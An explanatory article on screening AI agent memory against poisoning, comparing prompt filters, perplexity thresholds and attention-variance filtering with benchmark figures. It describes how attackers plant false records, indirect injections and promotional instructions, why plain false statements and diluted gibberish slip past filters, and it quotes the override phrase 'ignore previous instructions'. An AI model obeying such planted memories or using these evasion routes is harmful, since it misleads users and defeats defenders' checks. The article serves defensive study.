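# Screening agent memory one record at a time: prompt filters, perplexity detection, attention-variance filtering and what they miss

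## How agent memory works and where records are screened

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model works through a task in several steps, calling tools such as a web browser, a mailbox or a code interpreter. The model works from its context window, the text it can read at one time, and keeps none of that text after the session ends. Developers therefore give many agents a long-term memory, which is a store outside the model. The software saves short texts there during one session and copies some of them back into the context window in another. Each stored text is a memory record, which may be a fact, a preference, a summary, or a past task with its solution.

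Memory poisoning means getting a false or harmful record into an agent's memory so that it distorts the agent's later behaviour. The defences that need the least computation inspect records one at a time and discard the suspicious ones. How well this works depends a good deal on what a record looks like at the points where a filter can inspect it. The easiest way to find those points is to follow a harmless record through the system.

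### From conversation to record and back

*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes a memory system for agents and gives an example of why one is useful. If a user mentions being vegetarian and avoiding dairy, then asks in a later session what to have for dinner, an assistant without memory may well suggest chicken.

Mem0 runs when a new pair of messages arrives, typically the user's message and the assistant's reply. It sends the pair to a language model (GPT-4o-mini in the experiments), along with a summary of the conversation so far and the ten messages before the pair. The model returns a list of facts worth keeping, such as the user's diet. Each record is therefore already the model's paraphrase and may not contain the user's own sentence.

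Mem0 next uses embeddings to compare the new fact with the records already in the store. An embedding is a long list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Embedding similarity is a score for how close two of these lists are, usually the cosine of the angle between them, cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|), which is near 1 when the two point the same way. Mem0 fetches the ten stored records that score highest against the new fact, and the language model then picks one of four operations: add the fact as a new record, merge it into an old one, delete an old record that the fact contradicts, or do nothing. A false fact can therefore lead the model to delete a true record.

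When the dinner question arrives, the software computes its embedding, scores it against the stored records and passes the k best matches to the model, a procedure known as top-k retrieval. In *MIND*, a paper on a defence of the same name, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) set k to 5 and ran the search at every turn. The search returns the diet record because it concerns food, as the question does. The score measures only this similarity and doesn't indicate whether a record is true, who wrote it, or whether acting on it is safe.

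The model reads the retrieved records beside the task and, if all goes well, suggests something without meat or cheese. Liu and colleagues write the whole loop in two lines:

- Retrieval: M_r = R(q, M, k), where q is the query, M the store and M_r the records fetched.
- Writing: M ← W(M, (q, y)), where y is the full run of the agent's steps and the function W determines whether a record of it goes into the store.

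The loop feeds on itself. The agent produced y while reading old records, and y is now the raw material for new ones.

### Who writes the records, and when

A write channel is a route by which content normally enters memory: user messages, tool results, messages from other agents, or the agent's own summaries. Users seldom ask for a record outright, so the model usually chooses what to save from the conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved for 80 real users, who donated their histories. Only 84 of the entries (4%) followed a message that explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember, store or forget something. The study found these requests by searching for trigger words, so it may have missed a few that were oddly phrased.

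*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026), by an unrelated team led by a different Dash, sorts memory writes into its own four channels, based on what triggers the write and what determines its content. The team also tested two agents that read their memories differently. OpenClaw searches its memory only when the model calls a search tool. At the start of every session, Hermes copies its persistent memory into the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context window), so a stored record is present whether or not it is relevant to the task.

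Agents also differ in when they read and write memory. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for poisoning through memory, the agent writes after a session ends and reads before the next one begins, so a record from session 5 can't affect the agent until session 6. Liu and colleagues' agents search memory at every turn, which gives a bad record several chances to enter the same task.

### Two places for a check

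A defender can screen a record at write time, before the software stores it, or at retrieval time, after the search fetches it and before the model reads it. Liu and colleagues allow their defender only these two interventions.

Companies already use write-time screening in products. In a June post on guarding AI memory, Microsoft (2026) says its 365 Copilot assistant uses classifiers to detect and remove malicious input before anything enters memory. Microsoft also recommends treating retrieval as a separate risk decision and checking records again for relevance, age and signs of tampering, since a record that was safe to store can become stale or misleading.

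A write-time filter runs once per record and can use the surrounding conversation or web page, but nobody knows yet which question will retrieve the record or which other records will be retrieved with it. A retrieval-time filter can use the question and the other retrieved records, but it has to run again on every search. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a memory into six phases (writing, storing, retrieving, executing, sharing and forgetting) and finds that defensive work is most concentrated at retrieval.

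### Why poisoning outlasts a prompt injection

In prompt injection, the more familiar problem, an attacker places instructions in a web page, a document or a tool's output. The agent follows them because it receives instructions and data as one stream of text. The instructions leave the context window when the session ends and can affect the agent again only if they re-enter it.

According to Dash and colleagues, a prompt injection needs its text in the active context every time, while memory poisoning needs only one successful write. The two can be stages of a single attack. *MemHarmBench* (2026), a benchmark for cross-session injections, describes how an agent may store an instruction from an outside page as if it were a rule or a preference, then apply it in a later session when the page is no longer in the context. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI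 Agents* (Chu, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they play out within one model call, within one session, or across sessions through a write to memory. Plain prompt injection falls into the first two categories and memory poisoning into the third.

When an agent reads a poisoned page, it may do nothing wrong except save a note. By the time it acts on that note, possibly days later, neither the attacker nor the suspicious page is present. Lin and colleagues conclude that a detector limited to single turns cannot observe both the saving of the note and the action that follows. The record also doesn't have to contain a command. Dash and colleagues include attacks in which the stored text is a false statement of fact or a made-up precedent, phrased like a legitimate one.

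### The three filters and what they read

Prompt filtering uses rules, a small trained classifier or a language model to sort text into safe and harmful. It checks the wording of a record, or of the message that will be used to create one.

Perplexity detection also examines a record's wording. It uses a reference language model to compute the text's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the wording is, and rejects records that score too high.

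The attention-variance filter, or AV Filter, uses the attention weights inside the model that is answering. These weights govern how much each part of the context contributes to the next word. If they are spread too unevenly across the retrieved records, the filter removes the record that receives the most attention.

Liu and colleagues class prompt filtering, perplexity detection and attention-variance filtering as safeguards that need less computation than having a large language model reason about the memories. A-MemGuard uses the more demanding approach, working out a separate line of reasoning for each retrieved record and checking the lines against one another. The three filters need no further reasoning by a large model, at least as long as prompt filtering uses only rules or a small classifier.

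These filters are not always fast. Liu and colleagues timed several defences on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take some inference to answer. With Llama-3.1-8B as the agent's model, an episode took 16.8 seconds with no defence, 19.8 with a small classifier, 20.2 with perplexity detection, 46.1 with the AV Filter (nearly three times the undefended figure) and 69.3 with A-MemGuard. A simple auditor, in which a local language model labels each memory harmful or safe, took 19.2 seconds, less than the classifier, perplexity detection or the AV Filter. With the much larger DeepSeek-V4, the order was closer to what one would expect, with perplexity detection taking 33.4 seconds and the auditor 51.6. The time a filter saves therefore depends on the model and the set-up as well as on the kind of computation it uses.

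Liu and colleagues also call these filters record-level safeguards, meaning defences that accept or reject individual records by their content or immediate effect, without following the agent's later behaviour. The label fits the AV Filter only loosely, because it compares the records in one retrieval with each other and so may keep a record in one retrieval but remove it in another. It still counts as record-level in that it removes single records and works from a single response.

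### How researchers score a filter

Five measures recur in the tests.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Injection success rate (ISR) | Attempts in which the malicious record gets into the store, as a share of all attempts |
| Attack success rate (ASR) | Attempts in which the attacker's intended effect occurs, as a share of all attempts |
| Recall, or true positive rate | Harmful records that the filter rejects, as a share of all harmful records |
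| False positive rate | Harmless records that the filter rejects, as a share of all harmless records |
| Accuracy on clean tasks | Tasks that the agent gets right with the filter running and no attack under way, as a share of all such tasks |

ASR is the easiest metric to misread, because papers place the "intended effect" at different stages. Liu and colleagues report separate versions for retrieval, the agent's reasoning and the final result of the task. Dash and colleagues count an attack as successful once the harmful content is in memory, which is close to what other papers call ISR. They report later use separately, as a share of the attacks that got that far. For one class of attack on OpenClaw, 67.89% of attempts entered memory and 13.79% of those changed the agent's behaviour in a follow-up session, so about 9% of all attempts did both. Reading 67.89% as the share of agents that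 misbehaved would overstate that share by a factor of about seven.

Recall and false positive rate need to be read together, because a filter that rejects every record has perfect recall but leaves the agent with no memory. Suppose a store holds 1,000 records, 10 of them harmful. Filter A has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. It catches 9 of the 10 harmful records but also rejects 99 of the 990 harmless ones, so eleven of every twelve rejections are mistakes. Filter B has a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%. It loses about 10 harmless records and lets 4 harmful ones through. Those 4 may be far too many for an agent that can move money, but for an assistant that remembers recipes, losing 99 harmless records to Filter A is probably worse than the attack. Accuracy on clean tasks helps in choosing between the filters, because it shows whether the agent needed the records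 it lost.

Real detectors vary at least as widely as these invented ones. Dash and colleagues tested four existing prompt-injection defences on inputs designed to poison memory and on harmless inputs. PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter language model, caught 67.67% of the attacks at a false positive rate of 1.00%. DataFilter caught 23.00% of the attacks and flagged 53.33% of the harmless inputs, which is worse than flagging inputs at random.

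### Attempts outside the laboratory

Most of the published evidence on memory poisoning comes from researchers attacking test systems, and in November *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026) still introduced it as a risk that researchers are warning about. But companies have tried it on real users. In a February report on what it calls AI recommendation poisoning, Microsoft (2026) reviewed AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found about 50 distinct prompts meant to plant promotional instructions in the memory of AI assistants. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and were embedded in buttons or links that offered to summarise a page. Every case involved a real business, and Microsoft found no hackers or scammers. The figures count attempts, whose effect varied by assistant and changed over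 time as protections changed. Such prompts are hard to catch with a filter that judges a record by its wording, because a note that the user trusts a certain company resembles the preferences that memory is meant to store.

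## Prompt filtering: a screening pipeline tested on injected instructions and on false facts

Developers built the early prompt filters to screen what people type into chatbots and what the chatbots answer. Companies now run similar tools on agent memory, as Microsoft does in 365 Copilot. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, advises developers to filter tool outputs and messages between agents as well as users' text. Filters are usually built to detect instructions or dangerous topics, so they can miss a plain false statement that contains neither. The developer of one memory system has measured the effect of planting a few hundred such statements.

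### What each kind of filter looks for

Pattern rules take the least computation of any prompt filter because they need no model. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured the downsides of memory defences when nobody is attacking. One defence was a set of eight regular expressions (search patterns for text) that match phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" or "system prompt". If a message matches, the software blocks it before the agent can make a record of it. The rules catch only the phrases on the list, so an attacker can avoid them by choosing other words.

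Small classifiers learn from examples, so they can recognise phrasings that nobody listed in advance. Several build on DeBERTa, a family of small open models from Microsoft that developers use to label text. Meta's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M* model card describes one with 86 million parameters. Meta trained it on ordinary web text, user prompts, and known injections and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to drop its safety rules. The classifier is supposed to label a text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the rest of the text is harmful. An earlier version had a separate label for text that might lead a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it because it was too broad to be useful. On Meta's private set of jailbreaks, the new version caught 97.5% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 21.2%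 for the earlier version.

Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes a DeBERTa classifier that detects prompt injections only in English. According to the card, it doesn't detect jailbreaks and raises false alarms on system prompts. On 20,000 prompts from datasets outside its training, it had a recall of 99.74%, a precision of 91.59% (the share of flagged texts that really were attacks) and an accuracy of 95.25%. Together, these figures imply that it flagged about 9% of the harmless prompts.

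The third kind uses a full language model as the classifier. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) started this line at Meta by fine-tuning Llama 2, a general model with 7 billion parameters, on prompts and responses that in-house testers had labelled. Llama Guard receives a conversation and a written list of forbidden categories. It answers "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories involved. The original list has six: violence and hate, sexual content, illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. A wrong account number for a supplier in an agent's memory, or a standing order to copy a stranger on every email, would not clearly fit any of these categories.

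But the list is part of the input, so a developer can replace it without retraining the model. Many developers now skip the special training and give a general-purpose model a prompt that describes what to look for. This is called an LLM judge. Bhowmik also tested an LLM judge, sending each message on its own to Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite and blocking the message if the reply was "suspicious".

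### Harmless text that sets a filter off

Small classifiers are known to mistake harmless text for an injection when it contains certain words. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, gave Protect AI's classifier a programmer's question about whether it was all right to ignore a warning in some code. The classifier put nearly all its attention on the word "ignore" and labelled the question an injection, apparently because it had learned to link that word directly to the label.

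To measure the problem, Li and Liu built a test set called NotInject. They ranked words by how often they occur in a collection of attacks and in a collection of harmless prompts, then computed for each word w the difference

Δr(w) = R_b(w) − R_m(w),

where R_b is the word's rank in the harmless collection and R_m its rank among the attacks. Rank 1 is the commonest word, so a large positive difference marks a word that is common in attacks and rare elsewhere. A language model and three people with security expertise pruned the resulting list. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences around the surviving words, 113 each with one, two and three of them, and people checked that the sentences really were harmless. Since every sentence is harmless, every rejection is a false alarm. Four open classifiers, including Protect AI's and the first Prompt Guard, each passed fewer than 60% of the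 sentences. A coin would pass half.

Li and Liu also found a way to reduce the bias. They ran their own classifier on every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token the classifier flagged was one it had learned to associate with attacks. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences using those tokens and added the sentences to the training data.

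Newer guards mostly do better on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4 flagged none of the sentences with one or two trigger words. Of the 113 sentences with three, Llama Guard 3 flagged one and Llama Guard 4 flagged three. Granite, another guard model, flagged 1.77% of the sentences with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. A guard with a low false positive rate can still miss injections. Li and Liu found that Llama Guard 3 did well on NotInject but poorly at catching actual attacks, roughly as one would expect of a model trained to look for dangerous topics.

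Everyday conversation triggers filters far less often than NotInject, which is a stress test. Bhowmik ran several defences on five long conversations from LoCoMo, a public dataset, with three runs of 750 messages each. The eight patterns matched none of the messages. The LLM judge blocked 9 of 2,250 messages (0.4%), the same three in every run, and added 1.5% to the agent's token use. Neither detectably reduced accuracy, though the study could have missed a loss of a few percentage points.

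Bhowmik got a worse result from judging records at retrieval time. The same model saw each retrieved record separately, without the question or the conversation the record came from, and decided whether to trust or drop it. It dropped 2.2% of the records it judged, and 14.9% of the questions lost at least one record. An auditor who reviewed 50 of those decisions found a reason in the text for only 2. The prompts differed between the two tests, so timing may not fully explain the difference. Still, a one-line record gives the judge much less information than the original message, and a record it wrongly distrusts is judged again each time the search returns it.

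### Nine filters on five collections of text

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested all three kinds of filter on one benchmark. The paper concerns Aegis, an open-source memory layer for agents from Karunanidhi's own company, Quantify Labs. Aegis screens each record in four stages at write time and flags the record if any stage flags it.

1. Input validation checks length, nesting and encoding. It ignores meaning.
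2. A secrets detector looks for personal data, passwords, payment-card numbers and API keys (the codes that programs use to log in to a service). Its job is to keep such things out of the store.
3. Injection rules match patterns for overriding instructions, changing the model's role or sending data out.
4. A language model classifies the text. This stage is optional. When it is switched on, it runs only on records from untrusted or unknown sources, on records that several agents will share, and on records that the rules flagged but let through.

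Karunanidhi compared three configurations of Aegis with six other filters and an unprotected control on five collections of text. Two collections contain attacks. One has 263 direct injections, which address the model openly, and the other has 250 indirect injections, which appear inside tool results. The other three are harmless and consist of the 339 NotInject sentences, 750 ordinary instructions from the Dolly dataset, and 750 synthetic records that imitate what agents normally save.

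| Filter | Direct injections caught | Indirect injections caught | NotInject sentences flagged | Dolly texts flagged | Synthetic records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple patterns | 14.4% | 0% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | 22.8% | 0% | 6.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Protect AI's DeBERTa | 41.4% | 66.0% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| LLM Guard | 41.4% | 65.6% | 42.8% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 82.9% | 67.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
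| Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | 75.7% | 93.2% | 3.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Aegis, stages 1–3 | 14.4% | 62.0% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis, all stages, GPT-4o-mini | 67.7% | 74.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Aegis, all stages, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.1% | 83.2% | 3.5% | 0.1% | 0% |

The DeBERTa classifiers flagged 42.8% of the NotInject sentences, against 1.5% for the first three stages of Aegis. That agrees with Li and Liu's finding for Protect AI's model. It is probably one result rather than two, because LLM Guard can run Protect AI's classifier and its figures here are almost identical. Karunanidhi takes the 42.8% to mean that a memory with such a filter would refuse about two in five harmless records on security topics. This is a slight overstatement, since the NotInject sentences all contain words chosen to trigger false positives. The 4% figure for synthetic records is a better guide to daily use, though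 losing 40 records in every thousand is still bad.

Llama Prompt Guard 2 caught none of the indirect injections. Meta's narrow definition would explain this, because a command inside a tool's output may never mention earlier instructions and so contains no explicit override. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), which describes Meta's wider guardrail system for agents, says more generally that filters that inspect content are good at catching explicit jailbreaks, but that many real attacks hide instructions in documents or tool responses that look harmless in isolation. The classifier also caught only 22.8% of the direct injections, far below the 97.5% that Meta measured. The attacks were different, and the cut-off scores probably were too, so a recall figure from one collection evidently doesn't carry over to another.

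Karunanidhi's abstract misleadingly combines results from two versions of the pipeline. It describes a four-stage pipeline with 83.2% recall on indirect injection that flags only 1.5% of harmless text with trigger words, but no configuration in the benchmark did both. The full pipeline with Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 83.2% recall and flagged 3.5% of that text. The first three stages alone flagged 1.5%, but their recall was 62.0%. Even 3.5% is about a twelfth of what the DeBERTa classifiers flagged, so the comparison with them still holds.

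The secrets detector accounts for the entire 62.0% on indirect injection. Karunanidhi scored the stages cumulatively, and this detector caught all 155 of the indirect injections that were stopped before the language model. Those attacks tried to send data out and happened to contain strings shaped like credentials. The injection rules caught none of them, so an indirect injection without such a string would presumably have passed all three stages. The rules did account for the 14.4% on direct injection, but the simple patterns, which Karunanidhi included as a minimal baseline, scored the same there and on NotInject.

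So most of the pipeline's ability to recognise injections comes from the language model, and it isn't clear that the other stages improve on it. Used alone as a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught more direct and indirect injections than the full pipeline did with the same model, and it flagged just as few NotInject sentences. With GPT-4o-mini, the pipeline caught more indirect injections than the judge but fewer direct ones. The clear advantage of the early stages is speed. They take tens of microseconds per record, compared with roughly 200 milliseconds for the DeBERTa classifiers, so a developer can run them on every write and use the language model only for doubtful records.

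None of these attacks was adapted to the filters, so the recall figures are best cases. Karunanidhi built a test in which an attacker rewrites a text until it passes, but didn't finish it in time for the paper. The comparison also comes from the maker of Aegis, one of the products compared, although the paper openly reports the results that are unfavorable to Aegis.

### 360 false statements

Karunanidhi then tested Aegis on records that contain no instructions. The test used LongMemEval, a benchmark of 500 questions. Each question has its own chat history of about 50 sessions, and the evidence for the answer is somewhere in that history. Aegis stored every exchange between user and assistant as a record. For each question it fetched the 15 best matches, and Claude Sonnet 5 answered from those alone, with instructions to say so if they didn't contain the answer.

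For 120 of the questions, a language model made up a plausible wrong answer and wrote three short exchanges containing it, for a total of 360 planted records, about 1.2% of the corpus. For example, one user has 20 Spotify playlists, but in a planted exchange the user asks how many there are and the assistant answers 15. Apart from the wrong number, the exchange looks like any other conversation in the store.

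Aegis refused none of the 360 planted records. Accuracy on the 120 questions fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, or from 102 correct answers to 36. A planted record came first in the search results for every question. Planted records made up 20% of what the model read, or three records out of 15, so the search must have returned all three for a question practically every time. Karunanidhi attributes only part of the loss in accuracy to the model repeating the false answers.

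Aegis's screening was active. While loading the full benchmark before any attack, it rejected 109 of 124,462 genuine exchanges because discussions of software set-ups included things that looked like passwords.

The number of records "refused" may be a poor measure of the injection rules. According to a May version of the documentation for Quantify Labs' *Aegis Memory*, suspected injections are set to "flag" by default, and only secrets are set to "reject". If the test ran on those settings, Aegis would have stored any record that the injection rules suspected, with a warning attached. The count of refusals would then better measure the language model, which can reject a record outright when it is confident enough. Karunanidhi describes the pipeline as the same one that caught 83.2% of the indirect injections, a figure it reaches only with the fourth stage on. According to the paper, the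 planted records were not flagged either. This is unsurprising, since the model was looking for injections and a remark about playlists contains none. A model prompted to look for suspicious facts might respond differently, but the study didn't try one.

The other filters in the benchmark were not tested on the 360 records either, so the result of zero refusals applies to only one system. The attack also assumes someone who can get text into the agent's memory and guess what the user will ask. But the attack was weak, because the language model wrote the records in a single pass and nobody tuned them against the filter or the search. An adaptive attacker could hardly get more records past this filter, since it refused none.

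Karunanidhi uses this result to explain a broader finding by Dash and colleagues, that defences against prompt injection don't cover memory poisoning. The two results agree only in part. Karunanidhi's zero detection rate applies to plain false statements, whereas the best defence that Dash and colleagues tested caught about two thirds of their attacks, so many memory poisoning attacks must contain something that a filter can recognise.

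### Whether falsehood shows in the text

Karunanidhi argues that no amount of tuning would have helped, because a record's text doesn't determine whether it is false. A record that gives the number of playlists as 15 is false for this user but true for another user who has 15. A filter that relies only on a record's words must accept both or reject both, so it will be wrong about one of them. A filter with access to the right number could catch the false record, but Karunanidhi points out that the agent would then have no need of the memory.

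There is some evidence that when people lie, their writing style differs from when they tell the truth. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News*, tested whether the same is true of machines. They had a language model add sentences to news articles, sorted the additions into true and false by hand, and trained a detector to distinguish them. It was right 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead altered articles by adding or removing the word "not" in two places, the detector scored 53%. It could detect that a machine had written a sentence, but largely not whether the sentence was true. A newer detector might do better, but it would have fewer stylistic cues in agent memory, because systems such as Mem0 have a language model rewrite everything, true or false, before storing it.

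A better objection is that the argument works only for some facts. It holds fully for the number of a stranger's playlists but is much weaker for the boiling point of water, because a language model acting as the filter has that figure in its training data and can reject a wrong one without looking anything up. Karunanidhi allows for this by writing that telling true from false "generally" takes outside grounding. But the main purpose of an agent's memory is to hold information the model didn't learn in training, such as a user's diet or last week's decisions, and the filter can only guess whether those records are true.

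The argument also depends on the filter reading each record in isolation. A filter that can read other records can catch some lies because they contradict those records. In the playlist case, the genuine conversation was in the same store. Aegis separately scans the store for memories that contradict each other and links them so that someone can decide between them, but the 0-of-360 figure covers only the screening pipeline. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP03 Monitor for hallucination propagation* recommends scoring an agent's output against a reference text before storing it, and sending important outputs to a second model that checks them against the original context. AWS wrote this advice for facts that a model invents by mistake, but it should work equally well on facts that an attacker invents if the reference text is sound.

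Finding a contradiction doesn't show which record is right. The user may have deleted five playlists since the first conversation, which would make 15 correct and 20 out of date. Mem0 deletes an old fact when a new one contradicts it, and a system that prefers newer records in this way would keep the attacker's record here. A majority vote could also choose the attacker's number, since there are three planted records and only one genuine one.

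Karunanidhi's data suggest that a model can't reliably tell true records from false ones while answering. In a variant of the test with the same planted records, the search returned the genuine evidence for 119 of the 120 questions. The model saw both the true answer and the false one almost every time, but its accuracy was only 31.7%. It had no good reason to prefer one record to the other, which is why Karunanidhi turns to ranking records by their source.

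A consistency check also can't catch a false first record on a subject, because the memory holds nothing that contradicts it. The filter then needs a source outside the memory. An agent with access to the Spotify account could count the playlists, but only the user can confirm a preference, such as which supplier they trust. Microsoft has designed 365 Copilot to check each explicit memory write against what the user was trying to do. This could catch a preference that a web page inserted while the user was asking for a summary, even if its wording is ordinary.

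## Perplexity detection: likelihood thresholds tested on stored memories

Perplexity detection measures only how predictable a record's wording is, so unlike a prompt filter, it can be built without knowing roughly what an attack looks like. It works well on machine-generated gibberish, which researchers first used it to detect. But it can flag harmless records, because agent memory contains plenty of harmless text that is hard to predict, and it can miss false statements in plain English, which are usually easy to predict.

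### The score, worked by hand

A language model processes a text one token at a time. Before each token, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Perplexity combines the probabilities of the tokens that actually came next into one number:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)),

where n is the number of tokens and the sum runs over all of them. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

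Suppose a record has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.2. Their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 1.61, which average 1.50, so the record's perplexity is exp(1.50), or about 4.5. If the record also names a server, and the rare hostname adds four tokens with a probability of 0.001 each, each new token contributes 6.91. The average over eight tokens rises to 4.20 and the perplexity to about 67. A filter with a threshold of 40 would accept the short version and reject the one with the hostname. But the hostname is harmless, and the agent needs to remember it more than the rest of the record because it can't work out the name for itself.

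The score is an average, so it depends on the record's length. If six ordinary tokens came before the hostname instead of four, the perplexity would be about 39 and the record would pass. Averaging can also hide text that the filter should catch. Ten tokens of gibberish in a 200-token record of very predictable prose raise the perplexity only from 4.5 to about 6. Some filters score long texts in windows so that the gibberish is less diluted, but averaging the window scores brings back much of the dilution.

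The score also depends on the reference model. Many filters use GPT-2, a small model that OpenAI released in 2019. A newer model would give the same text a different perplexity, so a threshold of 40 is meaningless unless the reader knows which model produced the scores.

### A defence against garbled suffixes

Perplexity detection dates from 2023, when researchers had just shown that a search algorithm could find strings of tokens that made a chatbot comply with a harmful request when added as a suffix. The algorithm selected strings only for their effect on the model, so they were mostly unreadable.

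*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) found that requests with adversarial suffixes had very high perplexity under GPT-2. A perplexity threshold alone rejected too many harmless prompts, so Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain et al., 2023) tested perplexity filters on the same kind of suffix, scoring both whole prompts and shorter windows.

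Later tests on agent memory cite Alon and Kamfonas but generally use a plain perplexity threshold, without the classifier meant to fix its false alarms.

### Where to put the threshold

A developer can set a fixed perplexity threshold. *InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 40, and *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried 75, 100, 150 and 200. Nobody knows in advance how many harmless records a fixed threshold will reject, because that depends on the reference model and on what the agent stores. A threshold that suits a recipe assistant may be far too strict for an agent that manages servers.

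In *MemMorph*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored 300 harmless records with GPT-2 and set the perplexity threshold at the 95th percentile, so the filter had to flag about 5% of them. The measured false positive rate was 4.7%, or 14 records. Because this rate came from the same records used to set the threshold, it is weak evidence of how the filter would treat new ones.

Each store in that experiment held three poisoned records, so even a filter that caught all three would have been wrong in 14 of its 17 rejections. The developer also needs a collection of records known to be clean, because poisoned records in it can raise the threshold.

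Other researchers avoid the need for a clean collection by comparing records with one another. In the tests that accompany MIND, Liu and colleagues discard records above a loose fixed cut-off and then reject any record that scores above

median + 1 × scaled MAD.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) is the median of the scores' distances from their median. It is usually multiplied by 1.4826 so that it equals the standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution. A few extreme scores barely move a median, so an attacker can't easily shift the threshold by planting a handful of records.

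The drawback is a high false positive rate. About 16% of a normal distribution lies more than one standard deviation above the centre, so the filter would reject roughly one harmless record in six even without an attack. Perplexities often have a long upper tail, which raises the rate further. If the logarithms of the scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the filter would reject about 26% of harmless records.

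For example, suppose a search returns five harmless records with perplexities of 12, 15, 18, 22 and 27, and the filter compares only these five. The median is 18. The distances from it are 6, 3, 0, 4 and 9, and their median is 4. The threshold is therefore 18 + 1.4826 × 4, or about 23.9, so the filter drops the harmless record that scored 27.

With normal scores, a multiplier of 2 instead of 1 would cut the harmless rejections to about 2%, but more poison would get through.

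### Saved plans in Agent Security Bench

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on agent memory in *Agent Security Bench (ASB)*, a benchmark with agents for ten fields such as finance and medicine. Each agent saved its plan for each finished task and later retrieved plans for similar tasks as examples to follow. The attacker got a plan with a harmful step into memory. The detector computed the perplexity of each retrieved plan and flagged those above a threshold.

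The team varied the threshold from 2.4 to 4.8. These values are small enough that they are probably logarithms, corresponding to perplexities of roughly 11 to 122. The paper plots misses against false alarms and describes both rates as relatively high at every threshold. Low thresholds flagged too many harmless plans, and high ones missed too many poisoned ones. A language model asked to spot the compromised plans also did poorly, missing 66% of them and flagging 20% of the harmless ones.

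Zhang, Huang and colleagues attribute the failure to the simplicity of the harmful plans. An attacker may need only one step that calls one tool, whereas a legitimate task can take several steps of reasoning. A short, plain instruction is easy to predict. The plan format probably made detection even harder. The agents had to write every plan in the same rigid structure, so poisoned and harmless plans shared many tokens.

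### A threshold that stopped the poison and most of the memory

Tian and colleagues tested perplexity filtering on MemoryOS, a memory system that stores each user message together with the agent's reply as a "page". They used DistilGPT2, a compressed version of GPT-2, to compute the perplexity of pages. After the search retrieved pages, the filter removed any with a perplexity at or above the threshold. The poisoned page reached the model on 46.5% of the relevant queries without a defence and on 0% with a threshold of 40.

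To measure false positives, Tian and colleagues applied the same filter to harmless pages at write time. It rejected 71.8% of them.

By contrast, three prompt filters in the same test rejected at most 0.65% of harmless pages, but the poisoned page still reached the model on 35% to 39% of queries.

Short page length is a likelier cause of the 71.8% figure than hostnames or code. The harmless pages in the main test data came from synthetic conversations that GPT-5 wrote in ordinary English on 19 subjects such as health, finance and travel. Dividing the average length of the conversations by their number of pages gives only about 22 to 44 words per page, depending on the subject. A language model has little context at the start of a text, so it tends to give the first few words low probabilities, and in a short page those words make up much of the average. DistilGPT2 is also a weak model by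 current standards and may predict even plain sentences poorly.

The team tried a range of thresholds and reported the largest one that blocked the attack completely, which was 40. This spares as many harmless pages as complete blocking allows, but a looser threshold might have stopped much of the poison while rejecting far fewer harmless pages. The team could choose 40 only because it had the attack to test against, so a developer who had never seen the attack would have had no reason to pick that number.

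### What each turn of the threshold costs

Wang and colleagues report more detail, with results at four thresholds. They computed each record's GPT-2 perplexity at write time and discarded records that scored too high. They then measured the agent's accuracy on harmless questions and the share of attacks that changed its final answer. The accuracy figures below come from runs with the team's own attack, which produces fluent records. The last two columns cover two cruder attacks. One joins an optimised string to the false content, and the other is adapted from AgentPoison, an earlier attack that also relies on an optimised string.

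| Perplexity threshold | Accuracy on harmless questions | Success of the joined string | Success of AgentPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 86% | 59% | 39% |
| 150 | 85% | 55% | 17% |
| 100 | 78% | 19% | 0% |
| 75 | 71% | 0% | 0% |

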